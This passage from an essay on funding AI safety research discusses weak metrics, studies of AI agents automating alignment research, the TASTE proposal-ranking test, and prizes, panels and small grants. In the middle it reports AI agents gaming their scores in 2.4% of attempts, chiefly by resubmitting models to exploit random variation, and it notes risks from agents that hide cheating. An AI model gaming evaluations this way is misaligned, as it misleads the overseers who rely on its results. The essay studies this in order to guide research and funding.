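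Weak measures also make it harder to train new grantmakers. A grantmaker who never finds out which grants reduced the risk can't learn much from past mistakes. The funder can't easily tell which of its grantmakers has the best judgement either, so it is likely to promote those who agree with senior staff.

Still, better measures wouldn't remove the shortage altogether. Venture capitalists have a clear success metric in the money they make, but they need experienced partners to judge founders because the returns arrive years after they invest. Hazell also spent about a third of the job on work other than grantmaking, such as advising organisations and introducing people to each other, and a better test for deception would not have freed up much of that time.

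Funders could test the two explanations by comparing areas within AI safety. If weak measures cause the shortage, a grantmaker should be able to assess a proposal much faster in an area with good tests, such as resistance to jailbreaks, than in alignment theory. If assessment takes just as long in both, the delay probably comes from finding and vetting people.

Funders could also give the same proposals to two grantmakers who don't talk to each other. If they mostly agree, experienced people can recognise good work without a metric, and a funder mainly needs more of them. If they agree no more often than chance, hiring more grantmakers will divide the work without improving the decisions. High agreement wouldn't prove the grantmakers right, since people from the same small community may share the same mistakes. But very low agreement would be strong evidence against the staffing explanation.

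### AI agents on problems with a score

Two studies from August 2026 are the closest thing to an experiment on how measurement affects alignment research. In the first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. All ten already had public benchmarks.

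For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel:

1. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and proposed a training method.
2. Another AI model checked the code for cheating, such as training on the benchmark's own questions.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.
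5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would average 40% but have a geometric mean of zero.

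The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually did better than the original model in longer simulated conversations. But when the agents could improve their score on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. This is good evidence that several different measures of the same failure are much more useful than one, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

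Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents at about $4 an hour each would cost roughly $130 over that time, excluding the cost of the training chips, whereas eight hours of a researcher's work cost $1,200.

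The comparison favors the agents. They tested roughly 150 methods for each failure and reported the best, which gave them a large advantage, partly from luck. The human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues say that the comparison is not direct, and that better-resourced researchers at leading companies might have done better. But a cheap, quick score is what makes 150 attempts possible, and a human team making as many attempts would have spent far more money.

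The researchers also found agents cheating to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model so that random variation might give it a better score. None of the reported methods came from the cheating attempts. Agents with a stronger drive to score well, or more skill at hiding their cheating, would be a bigger problem.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best method scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only failures that researchers already knew how to look for.

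Without a benchmark for a failure, the agents would have had no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work, because each attempt would take much longer to score. A funder could therefore buy a lot of this research fairly cheaply wherever good measures exist. The scarce resource would then be people who can discover new failures and build trustworthy tests for them.

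### Proposals that experts struggle to rank

The second study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested whether AI models could help with the judging. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, based on questions that human proposals had raised. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

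Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The discussions showed that in 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, which more time would fix. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and only better evidence could settle most of these. Differences in how people weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success accounted for 21%, and better evidence might not settle those.

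To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. They estimated that other experts would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, picked the same one 60% of the time. The other models did about as well as chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

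With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Still, near-chance scores from such strong models make it harder to argue that judgement about safety research improves automatically as models become more capable. Some errors look fixable. Models changed their answers when the proposals were reordered, and they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, a factor the researchers had been told to ignore.

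The human results also have limits. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score about 15 proposals, or about six minutes each. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The proposals also came from one AI system that had filtered out its weaker ideas, so they were probably more alike than the applications a funder receives. Grantmakers may well agree more often than 53% of the time.

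A more basic problem is that TASTE compares models with experts' preferences but doesn't test whether the research would have worked, so a model could score 100% by matching those preferences even if the preferred research would have failed.

The two August studies fit the weak form of the claim fairly well. AI agents made quick, cheap progress on alignment problems that had a score, while models struggled to choose between proposals that had none. But the agents could also run experiments, and the models in TASTE could only read, so the difference in results may come from feedback in general rather than from an agreed metric.

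*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that if funders use AI agents on research that people can't check well, the agents could produce convincing results with systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned a model. Irving, who co-wrote the paper, now has $160 million to spend partly on AI-assisted alignment research. More money would make the problem worse if it increased the number of results much faster than the ability to check them.

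### Milestones, prizes, panels and small bets

Funders have several substitutes for a metric, the simplest of which is to pay in stages. Hazell describes making the second half of a grant conditional on reaching certain milestones. Milestones such as hiring a team or finishing a dataset are easy to check, and they help funders identify organisations that can't carry out their plans. But an organisation can reach its milestones while pursuing an idea that doesn't work, as the Human Brain Project did when it exceeded many of its targets for platform use.

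Prizes let a funder pay for results without choosing the researcher in advance. *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* asked for well-specified tasks with 2 to 20 examples of what an AI model should receive and produce, such as a link to a paper and a summary of it. The organisers thought generating good new ideas would help more with the hardest parts of alignment than summarising papers would, but the right answer is much harder to write down for that task.

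The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, found a partial way around this in 2022. It offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows, and judged each proposal by looking for a situation where it would fail. It gave out $274,000, although nobody solved the problem. A counterexample can show that an idea is wrong, much as a failed vaccine trial can. If the judges don't find one, the idea may be right, or they may have missed a counterexample.

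Expert panels reduce the effect of one person's odd judgement. If two judges agree on 53% of pairs, as in TASTE before the discussions, and scores follow a bell curve, the correlation between their scores is about 0.09. If their errors are also independent, the average scores of two panels of ten would have a correlation of about 0.5, and the panels would agree on about two-thirds of pairs. That would be a large improvement, but ten grantmakers are at least a sixth of the world's total, by Hazell's estimate. Panels also tend to favour proposals that most experts already find plausible, and averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all the experts share.

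The alternative is to fund many small projects. UK AISI leads the Alignment Project, which has announced its first 60 grants and £27 million in total support, several times less than Resolution alone will receive. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the need for independent researchers with different ideas as one reason for the company's $7.5 million contribution. If 60 projects each had an independent 5% chance of an important success, the chance of at least one would be about 95%.

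Giving small amounts of money to several projects works best when the funder can tell which ones succeeded and then give those much more. The US government could do this with its six COVID-19 vaccines because each trial produced a count of cases. If one of the 60 alignment projects has produced an important result, grantmakers will have to recognise it from arguments and partial tests, using the same judgement they used to choose the projects.
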